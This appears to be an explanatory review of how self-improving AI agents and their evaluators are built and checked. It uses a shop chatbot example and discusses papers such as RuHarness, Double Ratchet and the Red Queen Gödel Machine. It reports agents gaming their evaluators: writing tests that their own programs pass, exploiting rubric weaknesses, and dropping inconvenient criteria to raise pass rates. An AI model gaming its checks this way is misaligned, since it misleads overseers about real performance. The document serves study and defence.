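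Suppose a model reasons soundly on 50 of 100 five-choice questions, gets all of those right, and guesses the rest. The program keeps the reasoning behind every correct answer, which gives it 50 sound pieces and 10 bad ones, so 17% of its training material is bad. With yes-or-no questions, it keeps 25 bad pieces, or 33%. If the five-choice questions become so hard that the model reasons soundly on only 10, the same rule keeps 10 sound pieces and 18 bad ones, so 64% of the material is bad.

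Liu and van der Schaar rely on *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) for their claim that agents outgrow their mechanisms. Song and colleagues had models score their own answers, kept the answers with good scores, and measured how much more accurate these were than the full set, a difference they call the generation-verification gap. On school mathematics problems, the gap fell almost to zero after two or three rounds of training on the kept answers. In a separate experiment, a fixed model checked other models' answers, and the gap was smaller when the model being checked was stronger.

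Part of such a decline can be arithmetic. The judge for the shop's complaints chatbot passes 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. If 60% of all answers are good, 87% of those it passes are good, a gap of 27 points. If 95% are good, 99% of those it passes are good, and the gap is only four points, although the judge has not changed. Song and colleagues therefore calculate a relative gap, which divides the gap by the room left for improvement. In the shop's case, it rises from 68% to 77%. In their experiments, the relative gap grew with the computing power used to train the model, at least for some ways of checking. A more capable model with a smaller gap is therefore not necessarily worse at checking its own work.

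Their results are better evidence that a mechanism can fail on new tasks. Self-checking improved accuracy by less than one point on trivia questions, probably because a model that has not learned a fact cannot recognise it either. On small sudoku puzzles, it raised the largest Qwen-2 model's score from 9% to about 26%, but did almost nothing for the smaller models.

Even if a measure needs checking, the agent doesn't have to check it. People designed both frozen anchors and Netflix's weekly labels, and either can reveal a faulty judge. The case for giving the agent this job also assumes that people cannot keep up. Liu and van der Schaar argue that fixed mechanisms require people to intervene again whenever the agent enters a new domain. This problem is more serious when change is faster. The shop could relabel 200 answers every three months, but that would be far too slow if the chatbot rewrote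 itself every hour.

### Can an agent check its own criteria?

An agent's criteria may have the same blind spots as the agent. If the chatbot treats customs duties as identical in every country, it is unlikely to notice that its criteria never mention the customer's country. It may also favour criteria that it already meets. Suppose 25 of every 100 answers fail, 15 of them only because they omit the telephone number. The chatbot could raise its pass rate from 75% to 90% by dropping the telephone number criterion, without improving any answers.

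In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) examined 114 studies of self-improving systems and described a case of the first problem. A model's own judge accepted more and more of its outputs, while their accuracy against hidden answers did not change. New questions alone would not have exposed this, because the same judge would probably have overrated those answers too. Chen et al. therefore require an independent audit to use tasks that were not used in development and a grader without the development judge's systematic errors. Of the 90 studies that described their systems as recursively self-improving, only 60% reported results on tasks that were not used to select changes.

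An experiment on a related problem suggests that some blind spots can be fixed. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, had agents write programs for three games and two computing tasks, along with checks to flag when a program's assumptions no longer held. They then changed the environments so that many programs failed. The checks written by OpenAI's Codex missed 52% to 89% of these failures in four of the five domains but caught all eight failures in the fifth. In three of those four domains, a program could observe its own success, and there a simple outside rule missed only 7% to 9% of failures by raising an alarm when successes fell below half their usual number.

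Codex could usually repair the failures its checks had missed. When the researchers called it back without telling it what had changed, it fixed 69 of 77 missed failures in one game and all 92 in the two computing tasks. Its checks also missed far fewer failures once it knew that nothing else would call it back. With new programs, the share missed fell from 69% to 6% in the game and from 95% to zero in one of the computing tasks. Three open models given the same information still missed 84% to 100%.

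These checks monitored whether a program was working, so the results apply to evaluation criteria only by analogy. The results suggest that Codex was able to write better checks but that nothing in the original procedure encouraged it to. They do not address the worry about convenient criteria, because an independent evaluator defined failure and the agents could not change that definition.

### Dividing the work between people and agents

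Liu and van der Schaar do not propose leaving an agent to supervise itself entirely. They accept that it could get stuck in unproductive learning or move away from what people want. They also think that full human control would make learning too slow, so they suggest three ways to share the work:

- Under shared responsibility, people and agents each do what they are better at. The chatbot could sort thousands of failed answers by topic, and staff could decide whether any group reveals a missing criterion.
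- Under hierarchical guidance, people set the goals and limits, and the agent manages its learning within them. The chatbot could add checks, but could not remove the rule that every deadline must be correct.
- Under gradual handoff, the agent gains control as its abilities, trustworthiness and transparency improve. The shop could let the chatbot adopt minor changes after staff had approved its proposals for several months.

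Hierarchical guidance protects most directly against an agent choosing convenient criteria, because the agent cannot drop the most important rules, but it does not help if people left something out of those rules. Gradual handoff needs a sound way to measure trustworthiness, since an agent may build a long record of approved proposals only because the proposals were easy. Liu and van der Schaar leave open how best to divide responsibility between people and agents. They would limit trial-and-error learning to contained test environments until monitoring is robust.

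### Signals that a criterion needs attention

The table lists signals to monitor, drawn from research on judges, benchmarks and self-improving agents. Liu and van der Schaar do not propose this list, and none of the studies behind it tested all the signals together.

| Signal | Possible fault | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly every answer passes a criterion | The criterion no longer separates good answers from bad | The agent has mastered that skill |
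| The judge agrees less with the frozen anchors | The judge has changed | People deliberately changed the standard |
| The judge and staff agree less on fresh answers | The criterion does not suit new kinds of question | Staff labelled carelessly that week |
| People keep finding failures that no criterion covers | A criterion is missing | The failures are rare and unrelated |
| Scores rise but customers write again just as often | The agent satisfies the judge without helping customers | Customers now ask harder questions |
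| An unrelated evaluator does not confirm a gain | The agent has adapted to one judge's habits | The other evaluator is less accurate |

Each signal could have a harmless explanation, so it justifies investigating but not rewriting a criterion. Cao and colleagues also tried a general monitor that reacted to unusual patterns in a program's records. It missed few failures in the games Seaquest and Kangaroo and in one computing task, but it raised alarms in 52% to 69% of cases where the environment had changed and the program still worked. A team that revised its criteria after every such alarm would often replace good ones.

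When nearly everything passes a criterion, one option is to set it aside without deleting it. The system in *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) makes a criterion dormant when the failures it detects stop occurring, and can reactivate it if they return. But a high pass rate can also come from a bad evaluator, like the one Shahidi and colleagues broke on purpose by showing it only the agent's account of its work. Before setting a criterion aside, the shop should plant some failures and confirm that the evaluator still catches them.

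Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, agree that fixed evaluations may become less informative as agents improve. But they also cite an experiment with a self-revising metric in which improvements in the agent's skills did not show that the metric was valid.

### Testing the monitor as the agent changes

A team that gives an agent some of this work needs to know how well the agent does it. Liu and van der Schaar suggest measuring how fast the agent improves overall, how well it learns an unfamiliar task, or how well it performs each part of metacognition. The first measure is indirect, because an agent may improve quickly for other reasons, such as a better underlying model. For the third, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) lists abilities that a team could test separately, including estimating the chance of being right, noticing errors and choosing a learning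 strategy. The choice of strategy is hard to judge because the team must find out whether another would have worked better.

All these tests must change as the agent does. Suppose the shop asks its chatbot to predict whether each of its answers to 100 questions will be right. If the chatbot gets 60 right, it can predict success every time and be correct 60% of the time. If it later gets 98 right, the same strategy is correct 98% of the time, and the test can barely detect self-knowledge. The shop then needs harder questions, but scores on those can't be compared with last year's, so it should keep the old version of the chatbot and give both versions the new test.

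The shop can also test the monitoring directly by removing a criterion from a copy of the chatbot's rubric and checking whether the chatbot reports the omission. The shop should remove a different criterion each time, because a chatbot that has learned to look for a missing deadline rule may still overlook a missing rule about customs duties.

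## Experiments in which agents revise their own evaluators

If the shop's chatbot could rewrite both its instructions and the tests used to decide whether a new version is better, it could pass its tests every week without helping more customers. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) set up this situation with Atari video games in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*. Over ten rounds, seven language models each revised a program that played a game, along with the tests for that program. The researchers measured how well the programs really played but never showed the models the results.

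GPT-5.5's final program for Pong got a perfect score on its own tests and lost its real games 21–0. Its program for Breakout also passed all its tests, but averaged 7.4 points in real games, against 30.5 for a human player. This can happen without cheating if a model writes tests only for the situations its program already handles.

Rules about the tests did not help GPT-5.5, which scored 7.2 on Breakout when it could only make its tests stricter and 5.4 when the tests had to show that its program beat a trivial one. Adding a small hidden test that the model had not written raised the score to 15.2. The researchers' software rejected any new program that did clearly worse on the hidden test than the old one, and showed the model only whether the change was accepted. All six models had higher average scores with this protection than with none, though each average covers only three runs and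 the runs varied widely. Revealing the hidden scores to GPT-5.5 removed most of its gain, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash did equally well either way.

Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on what an agent can learn from its own evidence. Let V measure how different that evidence looks after good changes and after harmful ones, from 0 (identical) to 1 (always distinguishable). Then, for any rule that uses only this evidence,

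share of good changes rejected + share of harmful changes accepted ≥ 1 − V

If V is 0.2, the two error rates add up to at least 80%, so at least one of them is 40% or higher. More tests help only if they make it easier to tell good changes from harmful ones.

Three systems published in 2026 let an agent revise part of its evaluation and keep another part outside its control. RuHarness, the system in *When the Critic Falls Behind*, revises the criteria for diagnosing an agent's failures. Double Ratchet, the system in *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), revises the formula that scores the agent's work. The system in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) replaces the whole evaluator from time to time.

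| System | What may change | What stays fixed | Who supplies the fixed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| RuHarness | Diagnostic criteria and the software around the model | The score for each task | The designers of the benchmarks |
| Double Ratchet | The scoring formula and the agent's skills | Ten reference items and a second, hidden set | Whoever sets up the system |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | The evaluators and the agents they score | Labels for papers, proofs and code | Human reviewers and graders, and the benchmarks' tests |

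### RuHarness

A harness is the software around a model, including its instructions, tools and memory. The two scaffolds on the HAL leaderboard were harnesses. RuHarness improves one in repeated rounds:

1. The agent attempts a set of tasks, and the benchmark's evaluator marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
2. A language model reads the failed attempts and turns recurring mistakes into criteria, for instance that the agent must run any script it has written.
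3. A judge that does not know which attempts succeeded marks each one as satisfying a criterion, violating it or offering no occasion to apply it.
4. The ten most useful criteria guide the design of up to three new harnesses.
5. The best new harness replaces the old one only if it scores more than five points higher on a separate set of tasks.

A criterion's usefulness depends on how well it explains the current failures:

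usefulness = D + 0.5 × C + P + 0.5 × N − 0.5 × R

Suppose the shop's chatbot has 100 conversations, of which 40 fail, and one criterion requires it to ask for the customer's country before quoting a customs duty. The criterion applies to 25 of the failed conversations, and the chatbot violates it in 20 of them. It also applies to 30 of the successful conversations, and the chatbot violates it in six of them.

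| Term | What it measures | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| D, discrimination | Violation rate in failures minus violation rate in successes, where the criterion applies | 20/25 − 6/30 = 0.60 |
| C, coverage | Share of all failures that violate the criterion | 20/40 = 0.50 |
| P, predictive validity | Failure rate after a violation minus failure rate whenever the criterion applies | 20/26 − 25/55 = 0.31 |
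| N, novelty | Share of failures that violate this criterion and no other | 8/40 = 0.20 |
| R, redundancy | Largest overlap with another criterion's violations | 9/30 = 0.30 |

The usefulness is 0.60 + 0.25 + 0.31 + 0.10 − 0.15 = 1.11. A criterion that applies to only a few conversations can get a high value by luck, so RuHarness ranks criteria by a cautious estimate, the 20th percentile of the values that fit the data.

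Once the harness makes the chatbot ask for the country, violations become rare and the criterion explains few of the remaining failures. RuHarness then moves it through a life cycle:

| Current state | Next state | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | Rejected | It applies to under 20% of attempts, catches no failure, or flags over 90% of attempts, successes included |
| Probation | Active | P is above zero |
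| Probation | Retired | No violations for four rounds |
| Active | Dormant | Violations stay below 5% for three rounds, or the criterion applies less and less often |
| Active | Retired | P stays below 0.10 for three rounds |
| Dormant | Active | Violations reach 15% |
| Dormant | Retired | Four rounds pass without reactivation |

These rules are based only on how often a failure happens, regardless of how much harm it does. If the chatbot made a false refund promise in 3% of conversations, the criterion against such promises would become dormant after three rounds and retire four rounds later. Retired criteria never return, so a system that copied these rules would need an exception for rare but serious faults.

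On unseen tasks in five areas, including programming, mathematics and web research, agents based on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B averaged 53.7% with RuHarness, compared with 49.2% with the best rival method and 44.2% for the original agent. With GLM-4.7-Flash, the averages were 38.0%, 32.7% and 24.5%, respectively. RuHarness's lead with both models is encouraging, but the test sets were small. In software engineering, for example, its lead over the best rival with the Qwen model was two tasks out of 36.

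Another experiment with Qwen tested whether the criteria had to change. Keeping the initial criteria throughout gave an average of 44.4%, slightly worse than using no criteria (45.8%) and far below the full system. On office tasks, the frozen criteria covered fewer of the agent's failures as the harness improved. The revised criteria changed as the agent progressed. An early one required the agent to run its scripts, a later one to confirm that the output file existed under the right name, and a still later one to check that a file existed before trying to read it.

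However, the task score never changes, and RuHarness treats it as correct. If the shop's task score ignored customs advice, wrong advice could be equally common in "successful" and "failed" conversations. A criterion that caught the wrong advice would then score zero on both D and P, and RuHarness would never activate it. RuHarness can find criteria that no longer help explain failures, but it would discard a criterion that exposed a fault in the task score.

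### Double Ratchet

Double Ratchet is for tasks that have no reliable metric. It builds one by combining small detectors, each for a particular fault. For the shop, one detector might look for a missing deadline and another for a promise the shop cannot keep. The system searches for combinations that agree with ten reference items and give consistent results on unlabelled outputs. It then checks the chosen combination against a second reference set that was not used in the search. Meanwhile, the agent revises its skills and uses the metric to decide which ones to keep.

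Zhang and colleagues measured success by how much of the improvement from learning with correct scores an agent still achieved when it learned with the evolved metric. If correct scores would raise an agent from 50% to 60%, and the evolved metric raises it to 58.8%, the evolved metric retains 88% of the gain. Across programming, database queries and report writing, Double Ratchet retained 88% to 110%. A figure above 100% could be due to chance, and for reports the comparison was with the best available rubric, which may itself have been flawed, so such a figure does not mean that the evolved metric was better than correct scores.

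Ten items are very few for choosing among many detectors. A detector that is wrong on 20% of all outputs still has an 11% chance of getting ten random items right (0.8¹⁰). Among 50 such detectors with independent mistakes, about five would get all ten right. Testing on a second set of items not used in the search may expose these lucky detectors.

The reference items were still essential, because the metric collapsed into a detector that measured nothing useful when the researchers removed the safeguards based on them. This can happen because, for example, a detector that never finds a fault is perfectly consistent on unlabelled outputs. Removing the life cycle that adds and retires detectors did not cause a collapse. This is compatible with the RuHarness result, because a metric can avoid collapse and still become less useful over time.

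The safeguards did not prevent all gaming. In report writing, an independent judge exposed that the agent's new skills exploited weaknesses in the rubric. A single detector repaired the metric. A judge with information about the task then preferred the new reports to the original ones in 77% of the pairs where it chose a winner. This is good evidence that the repair worked by the judge's standard, but it does not show which reports human readers would have preferred.

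### Gaming an evaluator that can change

When an evaluator can change, an agent can raise its score through easier grading as well as through better work. *DecoEvo*, another system that revises rubrics, is designed to avoid the simplest version of this problem, in which a system keeps whichever rubric gives the current agent the highest score and so tends to select easier rubrics. A new rubric therefore has to be judged on something other than the agent's score.

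Even comparison with fixed reference scores can select a judge that doesn't work. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an optimiser that repeatedly rewrote the instructions of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, and kept the version whose ratings were closest to the reference scores. One rewrite replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without any ratings, and the evaluation program recorded a 3 for everything. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system adopted the judge with no rubric.

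Suppose, for example, that the reference scores for five projects are 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4. A judge that scores every project one point too high ranks them perfectly but has an average error of 1. A system that records a 3 for every project has an average error of 0.4, even though it cannot distinguish the best project from the worst. The optimiser in Wahi's system had no control over the reference scores, so the fault lay in how the system used them. Rejecting any version whose output the program could not read would have prevented this failure. Checking that the judge still gives different scores to good and bad work would catch less obvious failures.

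A widening gap between two judges' scores can also reveal gaming. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes scoring an agent's answers every 20 training steps with both the judge used for training and a stronger judge from another model family. If the gap widens, this suggests that the agent is learning to game the training judge, whereas a constant gap may only mean that one judge is stricter. The stronger judge can also be wrong, so this method misses any weakness that both judges share. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) similarly recommends using two evaluators for published results, one to guide the changes and another to produce the final score.

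### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

The third system takes its name from two older ideas. The Red Queen hypothesis in biology holds that species must keep adapting because the species around them do. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself when it can prove that the change is beneficial. Iacob and colleagues use experiments instead of proof. Their system keeps an archive of versions, each containing agents that do a task, evaluators that score the work, and an agent that edits the code of all of them.

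The system freezes the current evaluator for a period, so that it scores all work in that period by the same standard. At set checkpoints, it compares this evaluator with challengers on labelled examples, using a cautious estimate of accuracy: the 5th percentile of the values that fit the data. If the current evaluator is right on 80 of 100 examples and a challenger on 9 of 10, the estimates are about 73% and 64%, so the challenger can't replace it without more evidence. The current evaluator also stays if the estimates are tied.

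When a challenger wins, the system deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator. Suppose a lenient judge passed 90% of an old chatbot's answers, and its stricter replacement passes 70% of a better chatbot's. If the system kept both scores, it would rank the worse chatbot higher. In a run without deletion, the archive's rankings before and after a replacement had a Spearman correlation of at least 0.90, so the new evaluator hardly affected which versions the search favoured.

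On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the system's best coding agent passed 23 of the 28 held-out tasks (82.1%), while the best agent from a search with a fixed evaluator passed 21 (75.0%). Scores came from the benchmark's own tests, so the agents could not have gained by persuading a judge. On an older programming benchmark, the counts were 119 and 116 out of 166. Both differences are small enough that chance could explain them.

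The reviewer, which read each proposed code change and accepted or rejected it, may also have contributed little to the coding result. Every reviewer before the last accepted at least 81% of the changes that failed the benchmark's tests, so their verdicts gave the search almost no information. The last reviewer accepted only 21% of failing changes, but also only 35% of passing ones. The difference between these rates, which is the J used earlier to correct for a judge's errors, was just 0.14. This reviewer took over after the search had produced the winning coding agent.

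The paper-writing result is larger but harder to interpret. Four AI reviewers read 100 papers from each writing agent. On average, they accepted 40.5% of the papers from the best agent and 21.8% of those from the agent found by the fixed-evaluator search. The search for the best agent used about five times as many tokens. When the two searches used roughly the same number of tokens, the acceptance rates were 38.8% and 21.8%.

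No human reviewer read the papers. The four AI reviewers applied very different standards, accepting between 1% and 64% of the same 100 papers from the fixed-evaluator search. One of the four came from the Red Queen system. Without that reviewer, the acceptance rate was 42.0% for the Red Queen search and 25.7% for the fixed-evaluator search at equal search cost, so the gain does not depend on it. But the other three could share a preference for a writing style that human experts would not reward.

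The same study found good evidence that a fixed reviewer can stop being informative. In a run that never replaced its reviewer, the reviewer ended up accepting all 75 papers used to guide the search. It correctly judged 78% of the labelled human papers, compared with 91% to 95% for the reviewers in two runs that allowed replacement and deleted outdated scores.

Iacob and colleagues also tried to stop reviewers from favouring AI-written papers. Each time the system replaced its reviewer, it collected the AI-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them, regardless of quality. The selected reviewer accepted AI and human papers at similar rates, around 30%, whereas the best reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones. Equal rates would be fair if the papers were equally good, but nobody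 established that they were. The selected reviewer was also less accurate on human papers than the one from the fixed-evaluator search (80% against 88%).

The system's best grader gave the same grade as people on 67.3% of 548 mathematical proofs. Two control runs that never replaced the evaluator guiding the search produced graders that matched people on 56.0% and 65.7%. The full system's grader beat the better control by 1.6 percentage points, while the two controls differed by 9.7 points, so these runs do not establish that replacing the evaluator made the grader more accurate.

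### How an accurate evaluator can approve the wrong changes

The Red Queen rule and Wahi's optimiser both choose the evaluator that does best on a set of labelled examples. But a self-improving agent uses its evaluator for the narrower purpose of deciding whether to replace its current version with a particular new one. *When Better Gets Worse* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls how well an evaluator does this its improvement fidelity. An evaluator has high fidelity if the changes that raise the score it gives also improve the agent's results in use.

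They prove that an evaluator can be almost perfect on average and still have zero improvement fidelity. Suppose the shop has 100 possible versions of its chatbot, numbered from worst to best, with true quality spaced evenly from 0 to 1. An evaluator scores 98 of them exactly right but swaps the scores of versions 60 and 61. Its average error is 2 / (100 × 99), or about 0.0002, and its rank correlation with the truth is above 0.9999. If the shop uses version 61 and the agent proposes version 60, the evaluator approves the change and the chatbot gets worse. If the agent only proposes this change, every approval is wrong.

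The example is extreme, but a search for improvements tends to select changes that the evaluator overrates. Suppose the chatbot tries 20 changes in a week, none of which makes any real difference, and the evaluator's errors have a standard deviation of one point. The highest-scoring change will typically seem about 1.9 points better than the current version.

An evaluator can safely be used to pick the best change when that change is far enough ahead of the others. If its estimate of each improvement is off by at most two points, it could score the best change two points too low and a rival two points too high. The right choice is therefore guaranteed only if the best change really leads by more than four points. Agents that improve in small steps will often have to choose between changes with smaller gaps.

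A change can also alter the conditions it has to work in. A chatbot that grants refunds readily might do well on last month's questions, but more customers may then start asking for refunds. Wang and colleagues studied this effect in a simplified form of poker. When opponents had one step to adapt, 2.5% of the changes that looked like improvements made results worse. With eight steps, 51.7% did. In 51 of 90 decisions across three simulated settings, none of the options the evaluator rated highest was actually the best.

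These games were simulated and didn't use language models as judges, so the percentages are little evidence of how often a judge would mislead the shop. But the proof and the four-point rule apply to any evaluator, and they explain why a better score on labelled examples may not help a search. In the Red Queen system, the first three replacements of the code reviewer raised its score on labelled examples from 0.03 to 0.22, yet the new reviewers still accepted most of the failing code that the search produced.

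Wang and colleagues suggest saving expensive evaluations for cases where the result could change the decision. In a driving simulation with eight options and four expensive checks, the average loss from a wrong choice was 0.0055 with this method, compared with 0.0435 when the four checks were picked at random. The advantage was small or uncertain in several other simulations. At the shop, staff would compare the two or three leading versions on current questions instead of spreading their labels evenly over all 20.

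### How far the agents supervised themselves

RuHarness gained nothing from the frozen criteria, and the fixed reviewer accepted every paper. Both results support Liu and van der Schaar's claim that fixed measures lose their value as an agent improves. The two systems also show that language models can write usable replacements for such measures.

But people decided when and how an evaluator could be replaced. RuHarness's designers chose the 5% and 15% limits in its life cycle, and the Red Queen system's designers chose the checkpoints and the rule for comparing evaluators. The Red Queen system's editing agent could change its own instructions and tools, but not the rules for scoring its work. By Liu and van der Schaar's definition, most of this control is extrinsic. Of their proposals, it most closely matches hierarchical guidance, in which people set the limits and the agent works within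 them.

None of the three experiments tested whether an agent can recognise that its fixed reference is no longer valid. Researchers could test this directly by changing what people want halfway through a run, leaving the old labels in place, and recording whether the agent reports a problem. So far, the results support letting agents revise criteria under an outside check, but not letting them decide when that check needs to change.

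### When the anchors go out of date

Suppose the shop uses its 400 labelled answers as anchors and then decides that every good answer must tell customers how to reach a person. Sixty of the 300 answers that staff passed lack this information, so their labels are now wrong. The current judge follows the old standard and agrees with 94% of the old labels. A challenger that applies the new standard without error agrees with only 85%, because it fails those 60 answers. A rule that promotes whichever judge agrees best with the anchors will therefore keep the outdated one.

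| | Old labels | Updated labels |
|---|---|---|
| Current judge, old standard | 94% | 80% |
| Challenger, new standard | 85% | 100% |

A second, hidden set of anchors would not help if staff had labelled it at the same time as the first, because it would reflect the same old standard and confirm the wrong choice.

Wrong labels do more damage in a self-improving system than in an ordinary check. If one of 400 labels is wrong, a measured agreement rate changes by at most a quarter of a percentage point. But an optimiser may change its instructions to match that label, and the new instructions will apply to every later case. Wahi reports an example from contract review. The program that loaded the human reviewers' decisions had reversed some of them, and a corrupted label led the optimiser to delete correct compliance rules.

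Better labels remove these errors, but the evaluators still depend on the people who supply the labels. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators can drift if the anchor is weak or biased, and that a good anchor confines them to the judgments it already contains. A small anchor set is easier to keep current because staff could recheck ten items whenever the shop's policy changes. But if they miss one outdated label, a tenth of the evidence is out of date.

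The agent can help find outdated anchors even if it isn't allowed to change them. In the example, the challenger disagrees with the old labels on 60 answers, all of which fail to explain how to reach a person. Ordinary mistakes would rarely all have the same cause. Before rejecting the challenger, the system could show staff a group of answers like this and ask whether the challenger or the labels are wrong. If staff update the labels, the shop should compare the judges again and delete the old judge's scores, which still favour chatbots that never mention the telephone number.
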